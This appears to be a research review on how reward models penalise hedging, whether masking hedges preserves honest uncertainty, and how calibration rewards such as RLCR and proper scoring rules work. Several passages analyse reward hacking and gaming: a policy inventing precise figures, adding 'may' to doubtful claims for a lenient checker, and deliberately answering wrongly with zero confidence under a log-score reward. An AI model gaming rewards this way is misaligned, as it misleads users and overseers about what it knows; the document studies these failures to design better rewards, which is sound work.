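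Some developers deduct points for long answers, which can discourage hedging if the program counts words before masking the hedges. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds seven words, so a penalty of 0.01 points per word would lower the hedged answer's score by 0.07 points. That would reduce a 50% hedging rate to about 47% with β at 0.5, or to about 20% with β at 0.05. Counting words after masking avoids the problem.

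Even when hedges are masked, a rater may still be able to tell that an answer was hedged, for instance because the sentence reads awkwardly after a program has deleted "probably". If a tenth of the original 1-point penalty survives, hedging falls from 50% to 45% when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.5. When β is 0.05, hedging falls to 12%, the same level the full penalty would produce with β at 0.5. Masking therefore has to be most thorough when the KL penalty is weakest.

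### Training on correctness alone

Two published training runs bear indirectly on these predictions, because their rewards never depended on a stated confidence score. In one, Damani and colleagues used ordinary RLVR as a baseline for RLCR, their method of rewarding accurate confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Two-thirds of the questions were missing at least one needed paragraph, so the model had good reason for doubt. A program rewarded answers that matched the reference and used the correct output format, and the researchers didn't ask the model for its confidence until the final tests.

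Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, and also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| Training | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Same kind of task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
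| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Same kind of task | 16.4% | 61.7% | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 47.8% | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Same kind of task | 61.1% | 62.7% | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 62.8% | 65.5% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Same kind of task | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Other tasks | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 |

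Calibration improved a lot only where accuracy rose a lot. Where accuracy barely moved, calibration stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

Training on HotpotQA made Qwen2.5-7B more confident both on HotpotQA and on the other tasks, but more accurate only on HotpotQA. Its accuracy there rose towards a level of confidence that had always been too high, while on the other tasks the extra confidence made calibration worse. Average confidence can be estimated by adding accuracy to ECE, because ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy when a model is overconfident at every level of confidence. The estimate is about 93% before training and 100% afterwards, both on HotpotQA and on the other tasks. The confidence charts that Damani and colleagues published fit this estimate, since the trained model gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%.

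The same calculation gives an increase of 3 to 4 points for the other two models. Stated confidence therefore seems to have drifted upwards although no reward depended on it. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because Damani and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and confidence can drift when neither a reward nor a KL penalty constrains it.

Part of the increase may come from how the researchers asked for confidence. They prompted the original Qwen2.5-7B to include a confidence score in its output, but for the trained version they added a sentence after its answer asking for a number from 0 to 100. This difference alone might have changed the figures somewhat. But asking the trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so a better prompt did not help much.

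The reward also did not depend on the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, so any hedges there were in effect masked. In one published example, the question was the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, who was French and born in Lithuania. The original model reasoned that it could not be fully confident without direct information, and guessed that he was Italian. The trained model simply asserted that he was American. This is a single example, and only the original model was prompted to analyse its confidence.

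### Training on a reward model that was never shown confidence scores

The other run is closer to ordinary RLHF. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B that had been trained on example answers but not yet with RLHF. They trained both with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on about 20,000 prompts that did not ask for confidence. They then tested the models on six sets of questions and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 with each answer.

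Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as worsening calibration, but their detailed results are mixed. Across 24 comparisons (two models, six test sets and two kinds of prompt), expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 and fell in 13. AUROC, which measures whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, got worse in 15.

The table averages their results over the six test sets. The last column comes from a variant in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts did ask for confidence ratings, so the reward model scored those answers with the ratings included.

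| Model and prompt | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, PPO | ECE, supervised | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO with ratings visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, answer only | 51.5% | 54.1% | 0.426 | 0.411 | 0.459 |
| Llama3-8B, reasoning first | 58.3% | 64.4% | 0.348 | 0.298 | 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B, answer only | 55.2% | 55.7% | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.412 |
| Mistral-7B, reasoning first | 61.8% | 63.4% | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.333 |

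Adding accuracy to ECE again gives an estimate of average confidence. In all four rows, ordinary PPO raised this estimate by only about 1 point, from 93–96% to 94–97%. The reward did not depend on confidence, so this small change is roughly what the derivation predicts for a run with a KL penalty. Most of the improvement for Llama3-8B came from better accuracy, as on HotpotQA.

When the ratings were visible (last column), Llama3-8B's estimated confidence rose by a further 4 to 5 points, to about 99% or more, and the gains in calibration disappeared. The reward model's scoring helps to explain this. Leng and colleagues gave it two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating. It scored the high-confidence copy higher 97% of the time when people had preferred the response to its alternative, and 94% of the time when they had rejected it. Visible ratings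 made much less difference for Mistral-7B. That run used a different reward model, a lower learning rate and a KL coefficient five times as large, any of which could be the reason.

This is the closest either study comes to comparing a reward that depends on confidence with one that does not. Two other methods from the same study, PPO-M and PPO-C, change the reward to favour accurate confidence.

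### How far these runs resemble masking

Neither study hid anything from a rater. The models gave no confidence ratings during the RLVR and ordinary PPO runs, so there were none to mask. A policy trained with masking would keep writing hedges throughout training, and each update would act on text that contained them. The policy might retain hedging better because it kept practicing it, or it might lose hedges faster because they tend to appear alongside errors.

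Another limitation of the runs with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B is that the reward model scored the full text of each answer, including ordinary hedges such as "probably". If it penalised those hedges, as other reward models do, the policy could have learned to sound more confident, and that confidence could have carried over to its ratings. In that case, masking might have prevented even the small rise of 1 point. Leng and colleagues measured only numerical ratings, as did Damani and colleagues, so neither study shows what happened to hedges in ordinary language.

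A direct test would train two copies of the same model on ratings of the same answers, with the hedges visible to raters for one copy and masked for the other. It should then compare how often each copy hedges the same claims, since the overall rate of hedging can change just because a model makes different claims. Repeating the test with different values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, would show whether a stronger penalty preserves the hedging, as the derivation implies.

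Even masking that worked perfectly might also have little to preserve, because the starting models' stated confidence in these studies was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 on HotpotQA, barely better than chance. The supervised versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B averaged between 0.55 and 0.57.

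## Can doubt be removed from an answer without changing what it says?

The argument that a masked reward leaves hedging unchanged holds only if every answer can be cleanly separated into claims and hedges, and many can't. A good mask should turn the hedged and plain versions of a claim into the same text, so that the rater can't tell which one the model wrote, and keep different claims distinct. Every common masking method fails at one of these on some sentences.

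### Doubt, probability and abstention

In the sentence "This drug may cause liver damage in some patients," the word "may" can mean that the writer is unsure whether the drug harms the liver at all, or that liver damage is a known side effect that most patients never get. The phrase "in some patients" limits how widely the claim applies but doesn't express doubt.

Linguists distinguish "approximators" such as "sort of", which make the content less exact, from "shields" such as "I think", which weaken the speaker's commitment to it (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024, *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*). A mask should remove shields and keep approximators.

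One way to tell whether a phrase expresses the writer's doubt or is part of the claim is to ask whether a writer who knew all the relevant facts would still use it. With complete trial data, an expert would drop "I'm not sure" but would keep "in some patients" or replace it with a rate. The probability in "patients have a 2% chance of liver damage" is therefore part of the claim, and a fact-checker can compare it with the data. The percentage in "I'm 70% sure this drug damages the liver" describes the writer's confidence, so a mask should remove it. Forecasts are harder to mask because "there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" expresses doubt, but removing the percentage leaves "it will rain tomorrow", which is a different and much stronger forecast.

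Masking the doubt in an abstention such as "I don't know whether this drug damages the liver" leaves no claim to judge, but training still has to give the answer a reward. The model learns to guess if that reward is lower than a guess would earn on average, and to abstain if it is higher. Developers have to set the reward separately because masking doesn't determine it.

The table shows what each kind of mask might do to the sentence about the drug. The outputs are illustrations, not results from a real system.

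| Mask | What the judge receives | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only words of doubt | This drug causes liver damage in some patients. | Intact on either reading of "may" |
| Delete everything on a broad list of hedges | This drug causes liver damage in patients. | Sounds far more general |
| Rewrite in a neutral tone | Liver damage is a side effect of this drug. | Loses "in some patients" |
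| Split into short claims | This drug may cause liver damage. | Loses the limit and keeps the doubt |
| Remove a direction inside the reward model | The original sentence | Text intact, but its internal representation changes |
| Tell the judge what is style | The original sentence with a note on its style | Intact, but "may" is still visible |

### Deleting phrases

Deleting "may" from the drug sentence works only because "in some patients" already conveys risk. If the sentence were just "This drug may cause liver damage", deleting "may" would suggest that the drug harms everyone who takes it.

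Masking can also change what an answer says if the list of hedges is too broad. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) counts "many", "often", "sometimes" and "approximately" as hedges, and marks "up to" as one in a sentence about a grant of up to 4,000 shekels. Deleting "up to" there would turn a maximum into a fixed amount. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* similarly lists adverbs of frequency and adjectives of quantity alongside "might" and "probably". Lists this broad are suitable for studying cautious writing but not for masking.

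Deleting some hedges also changes the claim or makes it unclear. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) found that the most common hedging phrases in a collection of radiology reports were "or", "likely", "may", "suggesting" and "cannot be excluded". Deleting the last of these from "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" leaves "Pneumonia", which reads as a diagnosis. Deleting "or" from a list of two possible causes leaves no clear claim.

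*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a narrower rule in a prompt, which counts a phrase as a hedge only if it could express uncertainty in a sentence about any topic. This rule excludes "in some patients", because the phrase contains information specific to the sentence, but it would still count "may" as a hedge, whether the word expressed doubt or risk.

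Finding the hedges is error-prone. Paige and colleagues tested several language models on transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon, in which a human coder had marked the hedges. The best was BERT, a small model they trained for the task, which found 93% of the hedges, and 88% of what it flagged was correct. GPT-4o, given three examples, found 85%, but only 61% of what it flagged was correct, so a mask based on its output would often delete words that aren't hedges. Hedges are probably harder to find in casual speech than in written answers, because words such as "like" and "just" can be hedges in speech.

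If the detector misses some hedges, the reward model would still penalise them, so the policy could get a higher reward by switching to hedges that the detector catches. For example, if the detector reliably catches "probably" but misses "the trials were too small to tell", training would favour "probably", the vaguer warning.

### Rewriting in a neutral tone

A language model can repair the grammar that deletion breaks and choose a wording that suits the sentence. But models often change a text's certainty even when they are supposed to preserve its meaning. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 38–64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24–38% of the medical ones, depending on the model. Across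 the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase stated it as the cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Better prompts reduced these changes but didn't eliminate them.

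These figures depend on a subjective judgement. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare pairs of texts, agreement was low. GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average view better than a typical individual did, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34.

A rewriter that hides hedges from raters is supposed to remove doubt, so some rise in certainty is expected. The problem is that the rise is uneven. If the rewriter removes only some hedges, raters will keep penalising the rest. It may also strengthen plain statements, for example by turning "we found" into "scientists have discovered", so the hedged and plain versions of a claim still look different.

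Rewriting can also change the claim. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite research ideas in different styles, including a plain one without rhetorical packaging. Human annotators compared 40 of the plain rewrites with their originals and judged that 95% preserved the scientific substance. That is a good result, but changing the substance of one answer in 20 would still add errors to the reward.

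Developers can test a rewriter that removes hedges before using it. They can give it hedged and unhedged versions of the same claims and check that the outputs match, then give it claims that differ only in a number or condition and check that the outputs still differ.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Automated fact-checkers often break an answer into short claims and check each one separately. This can act as a mask, because the tone of the original answer disappears along with its sentences. *FActScore* (2023), an influential method of this kind, calculates

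f(y) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[a is supported by C]

Here A is the set of short facts in answer y, and C is a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The bracketed term is 1 if C supports fact a and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of facts that C supports.

If the splitting step drops hedges, this score is a masked reward. An answer with three true claims and one false one scores 0.75 whether or not the false claim carried a warning. Leaving out the false claim raises the score to 1. The score encourages a model to omit doubtful claims but gives it no reason to flag them. *FActScore* acknowledges that models may score higher by writing fewer facts. It also averages only over the prompts a model answers, which excludes abstentions from the model's overall score. A training reward can't exclude them in the same way.

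Claims are harder to check if the splitting step keeps their hedges. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact. That assumption often fails for "This drug may cause liver damage." A strict checker might require evidence of harm, while a lenient one might accept the claim because nothing rules it out. With a lenient checker, a policy could get a higher reward by adding "may" to claims it rates as likely to be wrong.

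Existing splitters treat hedges differently. The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026) tells the splitter to keep the same modality, including words such as "may", so a splitter that follows it doesn't hide doubt. An automatic check for lost wording uses a list of 27 reporting verbs, such as "said" and "suggested", so it could miss a dropped "may". *TriQua* (2026) first keeps only objective statements that a fact-checker could verify, which should remove a sentence such as "I'm not sure about this". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits answers into assertions but also measures how decisively the model makes them, so the doubt can be scored separately.

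Splitting a medical answer into separate claims can lose the conditions attached to them. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) applied FActScore's prompt to a sentence that began "If the tests are rare or uncommon" and went on to say that doctors "may recommend" a specialist. The output included "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist," which kept the hedge but turned the condition into a separate assertion. A qualifier such as "in some patients" could disappear in a similar way.

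Two annotators checked the claims that three methods extracted from three medical answers. FActScore's method dropped a condition or modifier from 17 of its 75 claims, compared with 4 of 39 for MedScore, which Huang and colleagues designed for medical text. VeriScore dropped none, but it extracted only 10 claims, and it found none in 15% of a larger set of 300 answers, each based on a doctor's reply. Three answers are too few for reliable error rates, but the choice of method clearly affected scores on the full set. When the researchers checked the claims against medical literature, the average score was 45% with FActScore's method, 63% with MedScore and 65% with VeriScore.

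A splitter can also replace a doubtful claim with one that is trivially true. One writer had "heard of using laxatives" to lose weight but advised against it. MedScore turned this into the claim that laxatives are "mentioned" as a weight-loss method, which is true whether or not they work.

Splitting is more reliable on simpler text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims taken from answers about people, science and geography, and found only one that misstated the original answer. But they had no separate criterion for hedges, and factual profiles probably contain fewer conditions than medical advice. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) suggests that the examples in a prompt matter more than its instructions, so developers who want to remove doubt but keep conditions should include examples like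 the drug sentence, not just a rule.

### Removing the hedging direction from a reward model

*One Bias After Another* changes how a reward model represents an answer, leaving the text as it is. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from the final set. The researchers looked for a direction in these activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones.

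They gave each reward model pairs of answers that differed only in their opening, using the same hedged and plain openings as in their test of the bias. For each answer, they recorded the final-layer activation at the last token. They then subtracted the average for plain answers from the average for hedged ones and scaled the result to length 1:

v = (mean of a_hedged − mean of a_plain) / ‖mean of a_hedged − mean of a_plain‖

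This is a difference-of-means probe. To correct the score of a new answer with activation a, they removed the part of a that lies along v:

a_new = a − α (v · a) v

The strength α sets how much of the component along v to remove. For hedging, the researchers used α = 1, which removes all of it. To remove several directions, they first made them perpendicular to one another and then subtracted each in turn.

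Before the correction, hedging the right answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points. Afterwards, the effect was close to zero. The table shows how often each model scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version, as simple averages over the four benchmarks. "Ranks correctly" means the model scored the right answer above the wrong one when neither was hedged. In the last column, a negative number means hedging the right answer made the model more accurate.

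| Reward model | Plain preferred, ranks correctly: before → after | Plain preferred, ranks wrongly: before → after | Accuracy lost to a hedge, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 70% → 59% | 54% → 40% | −3.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 99% → 63% | 91% → 39% | −1.5 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 97% → 68% | 92% → 48% | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 95% → 72% | 74% → 33% | 0.5 points |
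| Skywork Llama 8B | 98% → 65% | 94% → 39% | 0.8 points |

After the correction, all five models still tended to prefer the plain version when they ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when they ranked them wrongly. The exceptions were on school mathematics, where Skywork Qwen 8B preferred the plain version in 61% of the cases it ranked wrongly, and Skywork Llama 8B in 51%.

The correction did little harm to the models' general ability to rank answers. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, four models' scores changed by no more than 0.6 points, while the OpenAssistant model's fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. The probe also affected wording other than the phrase used to build it. In 257 cases where the correction changed which RewardBench 2 answer a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of both answers from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, and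 the previously preferred ones averaged 2.40.

The correction can also change the scale of the rewards. In one Skywork model, it shrank the average gap between good and bad RewardBench 2 answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. With the same KL penalty weight β, the reward would then pull the policy towards good answers about a quarter as strongly.

### Why removing a bias differs from removing information

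The correction removed most of the models' general penalty for hedges but left a more selective response to them. Whether the corrected models scored the hedged or the plain version of an answer higher depended on whether they ranked the answers correctly. If they could no longer detect hedges at all, they would have given both versions the same score.

For example, suppose a hedge lowers the score by 5 points when the reward model ranks the answers correctly and by 3 points when it ranks them wrongly, and both cases are equally common. The average penalty is 4 points. Removing that average leaves a 1-point penalty in the first case and a 1-point bonus in the second. The 2-point difference between the cases existed before, but it was harder to see because the hedge was penalized in both.

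Reward models usually compute the final score as a weighted sum of the activations. In that case, removing the probe's direction, v, makes the average score difference between hedged and plain answers exactly zero on the pairs used to build the probe, because the average difference between their activations lies entirely along v. Individual pairs can still differ in other directions.

The correction therefore isn't a mask, so the result for masked rewards doesn't apply to it. A policy trained with a corrected reward model could learn to hedge more on some claims and less on others. That might make it more honest, but it would be learning from the reward model's uncertainty, which may not match its own. The researchers didn't train a policy with the correction, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

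A test in *One Bias After Another* shows that the same method can also remove useful information. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then measured the Spearman correlation between the top-scoring label and whether the model had picked the right answer without labels. A higher correlation means the model scored high confidence highest more often on questions it got right. They built a probe for each label and removed all three probe directions at different strengths.

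| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models. The Llama models' preferred labels already reflected whether they were right, so the removed directions seem to have contained useful information as well as bias. Half-strength removal helped the AllenAI model and made no clear difference to Skywork Llama 8B.

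At α = 1.5, the formula subtracts 1.5 times the original amount, leaving half that amount in the opposite direction. The correlation fell to almost zero in all three Skywork models, perhaps because each began to favour one label regardless of the answer. Researchers therefore have to find the best α for each model separately, using questions with known answers.

An internal correction has the advantage of leaving "in some patients" in the drug sentence. But the reward model might represent "may" in a similar way whether it expresses doubt or describes a risk. Removing the direction that represents doubt could then make "may cause" and "causes" harder to tell apart. The experiments changed only the opening of each answer, so they don't test this. The method also needs access to a model's activations, so it can't be used with human raters or with models available only through an online service.

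### Telling the judge what is style

A judge can also receive the full text with a note about which features are stylistic. Ji and colleagues tested this with SciStyleExtractor, a small model that reads a research idea and describes its style to a second model, which acts as judge and needs no retraining. The note gives the type of style, an estimate of how far it departs from neutral writing, and instructions on what to discount. For example, it might label an idea overconfident and include a warning not to reward the tone.

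The researchers trained the extractor until a judge using its notes gave evaluations similar to those of a judge using ideal notes. The test used 600 ideas from machine-learning papers, each in 15 versions. Some versions changed only the style, while others added or removed substance or introduced a flaw.

The table averages the results for four general-purpose judges. Style bias is the average difference in score between a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase, so lower is better. Recognition is how often the judge gave the higher score to the version with better substance. The last column shows recognition when the weaker idea had the more persuasive style.

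| What the judge received | Style bias | Recognition | Recognition against persuasive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea only | 0.566 | 50% | 55% |
| A prompt to consider the effect of style | 0.581 | 55% | 57% |
| Notes from a general language model | 0.999 | 56% | 85% |
| Notes from the trained extractor | 0.501 | 76% | 90% |

Asking judges to consider style hardly helped. Notes from a general language model made them much better at resisting persuasive writing but nearly doubled the style bias, which suggests the judges overcorrected. The trained extractor gave the best overall balance.

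Its small average reduction in style bias combines decreases for some judges with increases for others. Averaged over the three test settings, bias fell from 0.64 to 0.38 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.98 to 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B. But it rose for the judges that were least biased to begin with, from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Low bias alone can also be misleading. In one setting, a specialised reviewing model had a style bias of only 0.08, but it gave almost every version the same score and never scored the better idea higher. Any mask needs to be checked both for bias and for whether raters can still recognise the better answer, because a rater who sees too little of an answer will also seem fair.

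These experiments covered overconfidence, hype and wordiness, not hedges on individual claims. For the drug sentence, the note would still have to specify whether "may" expresses doubt or risk. If the note were wrong, the judge could still read the original sentence and ignore the note, which isn't possible once the hedge is deleted. But the judge always sees the hedge and may still react to it.

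### What tone and detail still reveal

A mask that removes every hedge still leaves clues to how much the writer knew. One answer might say that a drug causes liver damage in some patients, while another gives the rate, the usual time of onset and the warning signs. A rater will reasonably conclude that the second writer knows more. A mask should keep this difference, because hiding it would mean hiding content.

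However, a policy can invent detail. Suppose it writes "I'm guessing, but about 1 patient in 5,000." A mask that deletes "I'm guessing, but about" shows the rater an exact figure. If the rater can't check it, the figure may get a higher reward than an honest "in some patients". Masking would then encourage precise guesses. The hedge would be the reader's only protection, and training would not reward the policy for keeping it.

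*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) describes a more general form of this problem, in which correcting one bias in a reward model can lead the policy to exploit another feature that tends to occur alongside it. In one experiment, a penalty for long answers shortened them, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Hiding hedges could similarly lead the policy to exploit detail, length or an authoritative tone.

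Lamparth also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can give the same results whether a correction has worked, gone too far or moved the problem elsewhere. A policy in training writes new kinds of answers, which the fixed set may not contain. Good results on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 therefore can't establish that a mask is safe to train with. Developers also need to check the claims and hedges that the trained policy writes.

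## How can a stated confidence be rewarded for being accurate?

The most direct way to teach a model which of its claims to hedge is to have it state its confidence as a number and have a program compare that number with an answer key. No rater judges the confidence, so raters' preference for assured prose doesn't affect the score. Masking hedges can't teach a model which claims to hedge.

### Scores that favour honesty

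Some ways of scoring stated confidence against the outcome reward exaggeration. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model loses points equal to the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If it states 0.6, it loses 0.4 points when the answer is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, an average of 0.48. If it states 1, it loses nothing when the answer is right and a full point when it is wrong, an average of 0.40. Training on this score would therefore make the model overconfident.

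A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score, which squares the distance, is one example. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on how uncertain the answer is, so changing q can't reduce it. The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. At p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1, so honesty is now the better strategy.

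An answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it. As Damani and colleagues point out, p describes the uncertainty of a forecaster with limited information.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

A model could avoid the Brier penalty entirely by writing nonsense and giving it zero confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with a point for each right answer. Their method is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

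R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the correctness point is worth p. Subtracting the average Brier penalty gives

E[R] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

When an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns an expected reward of 0.36, stating 1 earns 0.20 and stating 0 earns nothing. For any answer, the best confidence to state is the true probability that it is correct. A model that states this probability earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In theory, the calibration penalty therefore does not reduce accuracy.

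The penalty weakens the incentive to improve on the hardest questions and strengthens it on those the model mostly gets right. Under ordinary RLVR, which rewards correctness alone, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward, as does raising it from 80% to 90%. Under RLCR, the first improvement adds only 0.03 and the second adds 0.17.

### What RLCR achieved

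In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same 20,000 HotpotQA questions as the RLVR baseline. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. The table compares RLVR with RLCR for this run and three others. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Tested on | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR | ECE, RLVR → RLCR | AUROC, RLVR → RLCR |
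|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Same kind of task | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Same kind of task | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 50.8% → 49.3% | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Same kind of task | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.58 |
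| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 65.5% → 65.6% | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Same kind of task | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Other tasks | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

RLCR improved calibration in every row and changed accuracy by less than 3 points. The gains on unfamiliar tasks matter because RLVR had made Qwen2.5-7B's calibration on those tasks worse than it was before training. But an ECE of about 0.2 is still large, since it means that stated confidence typically differs from actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

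Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. They also trained a second full-size model to predict when the RLVR model was right. This second model nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, and had an ECE of 0.24 on the other tasks, but this approach requires running two models.

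RLCR's results look weaker when compared with a model that always states its average accuracy. On HotpotQA, all three models were right about 62% of the time, so always stating that figure would give each a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR reached 0.21 with Qwen2.5-7B, 0.24 with OLMo-2-7B and 0.28 with Qwen3-8B, so only Qwen2.5-7B clearly beat the constant. The other two became less overconfident, but their stated confidence did not do much to separate right from wrong answers on HotpotQA, although their AUROC was better on other tasks.

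Averages can hide opposite failures. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, every method was right about 90% of the time. The RLVR model stated 85–100% confidence on nearly everything, so it looked well calibrated there only because its confidence happened to match its accuracy.

In mathematics, RLCR's written analyses tended to be generic. Damani and colleagues tried to improve them with a supervised warm-up on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. On those tasks, the model often worked out the right answer and then put an apparently random number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt warning against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned in mathematics training rather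 than from lost knowledge.

RLCR can also leave a model confident in several answers that can't all be true. When the researchers sampled different answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidences often added up to more than 100%. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) had a model list three answers at once and scored each confidence separately. Where only one answer could be right, they required the confidences to total at most 100%. In a medical example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

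Listing several answers tells a reader what else to consider, but the first answer can be less accurate. On medical diagnosis problems, the lists contained an average of 0.77 right answers, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The first answer on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model's answers.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

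RLCR's guarantee depends on the balance between its two parts. The logarithmic score shows how easily this balance can fail. It is also a proper scoring rule, with a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a right answer still earns 1 point, an honest model's expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, this is about −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so the model does better by giving one, even though it would probably have got the question right. The table shows the honest reward for several rules, all of which give 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

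| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Brier penalty doubled | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, giving up is better than answering honestly whenever the chance of being right, p, is below about 65%. Doubling the Brier penalty makes giving up better when p is below 50%. If the Brier penalty has weight k, an honest answer earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight for which an honest answer never has a negative expected reward.

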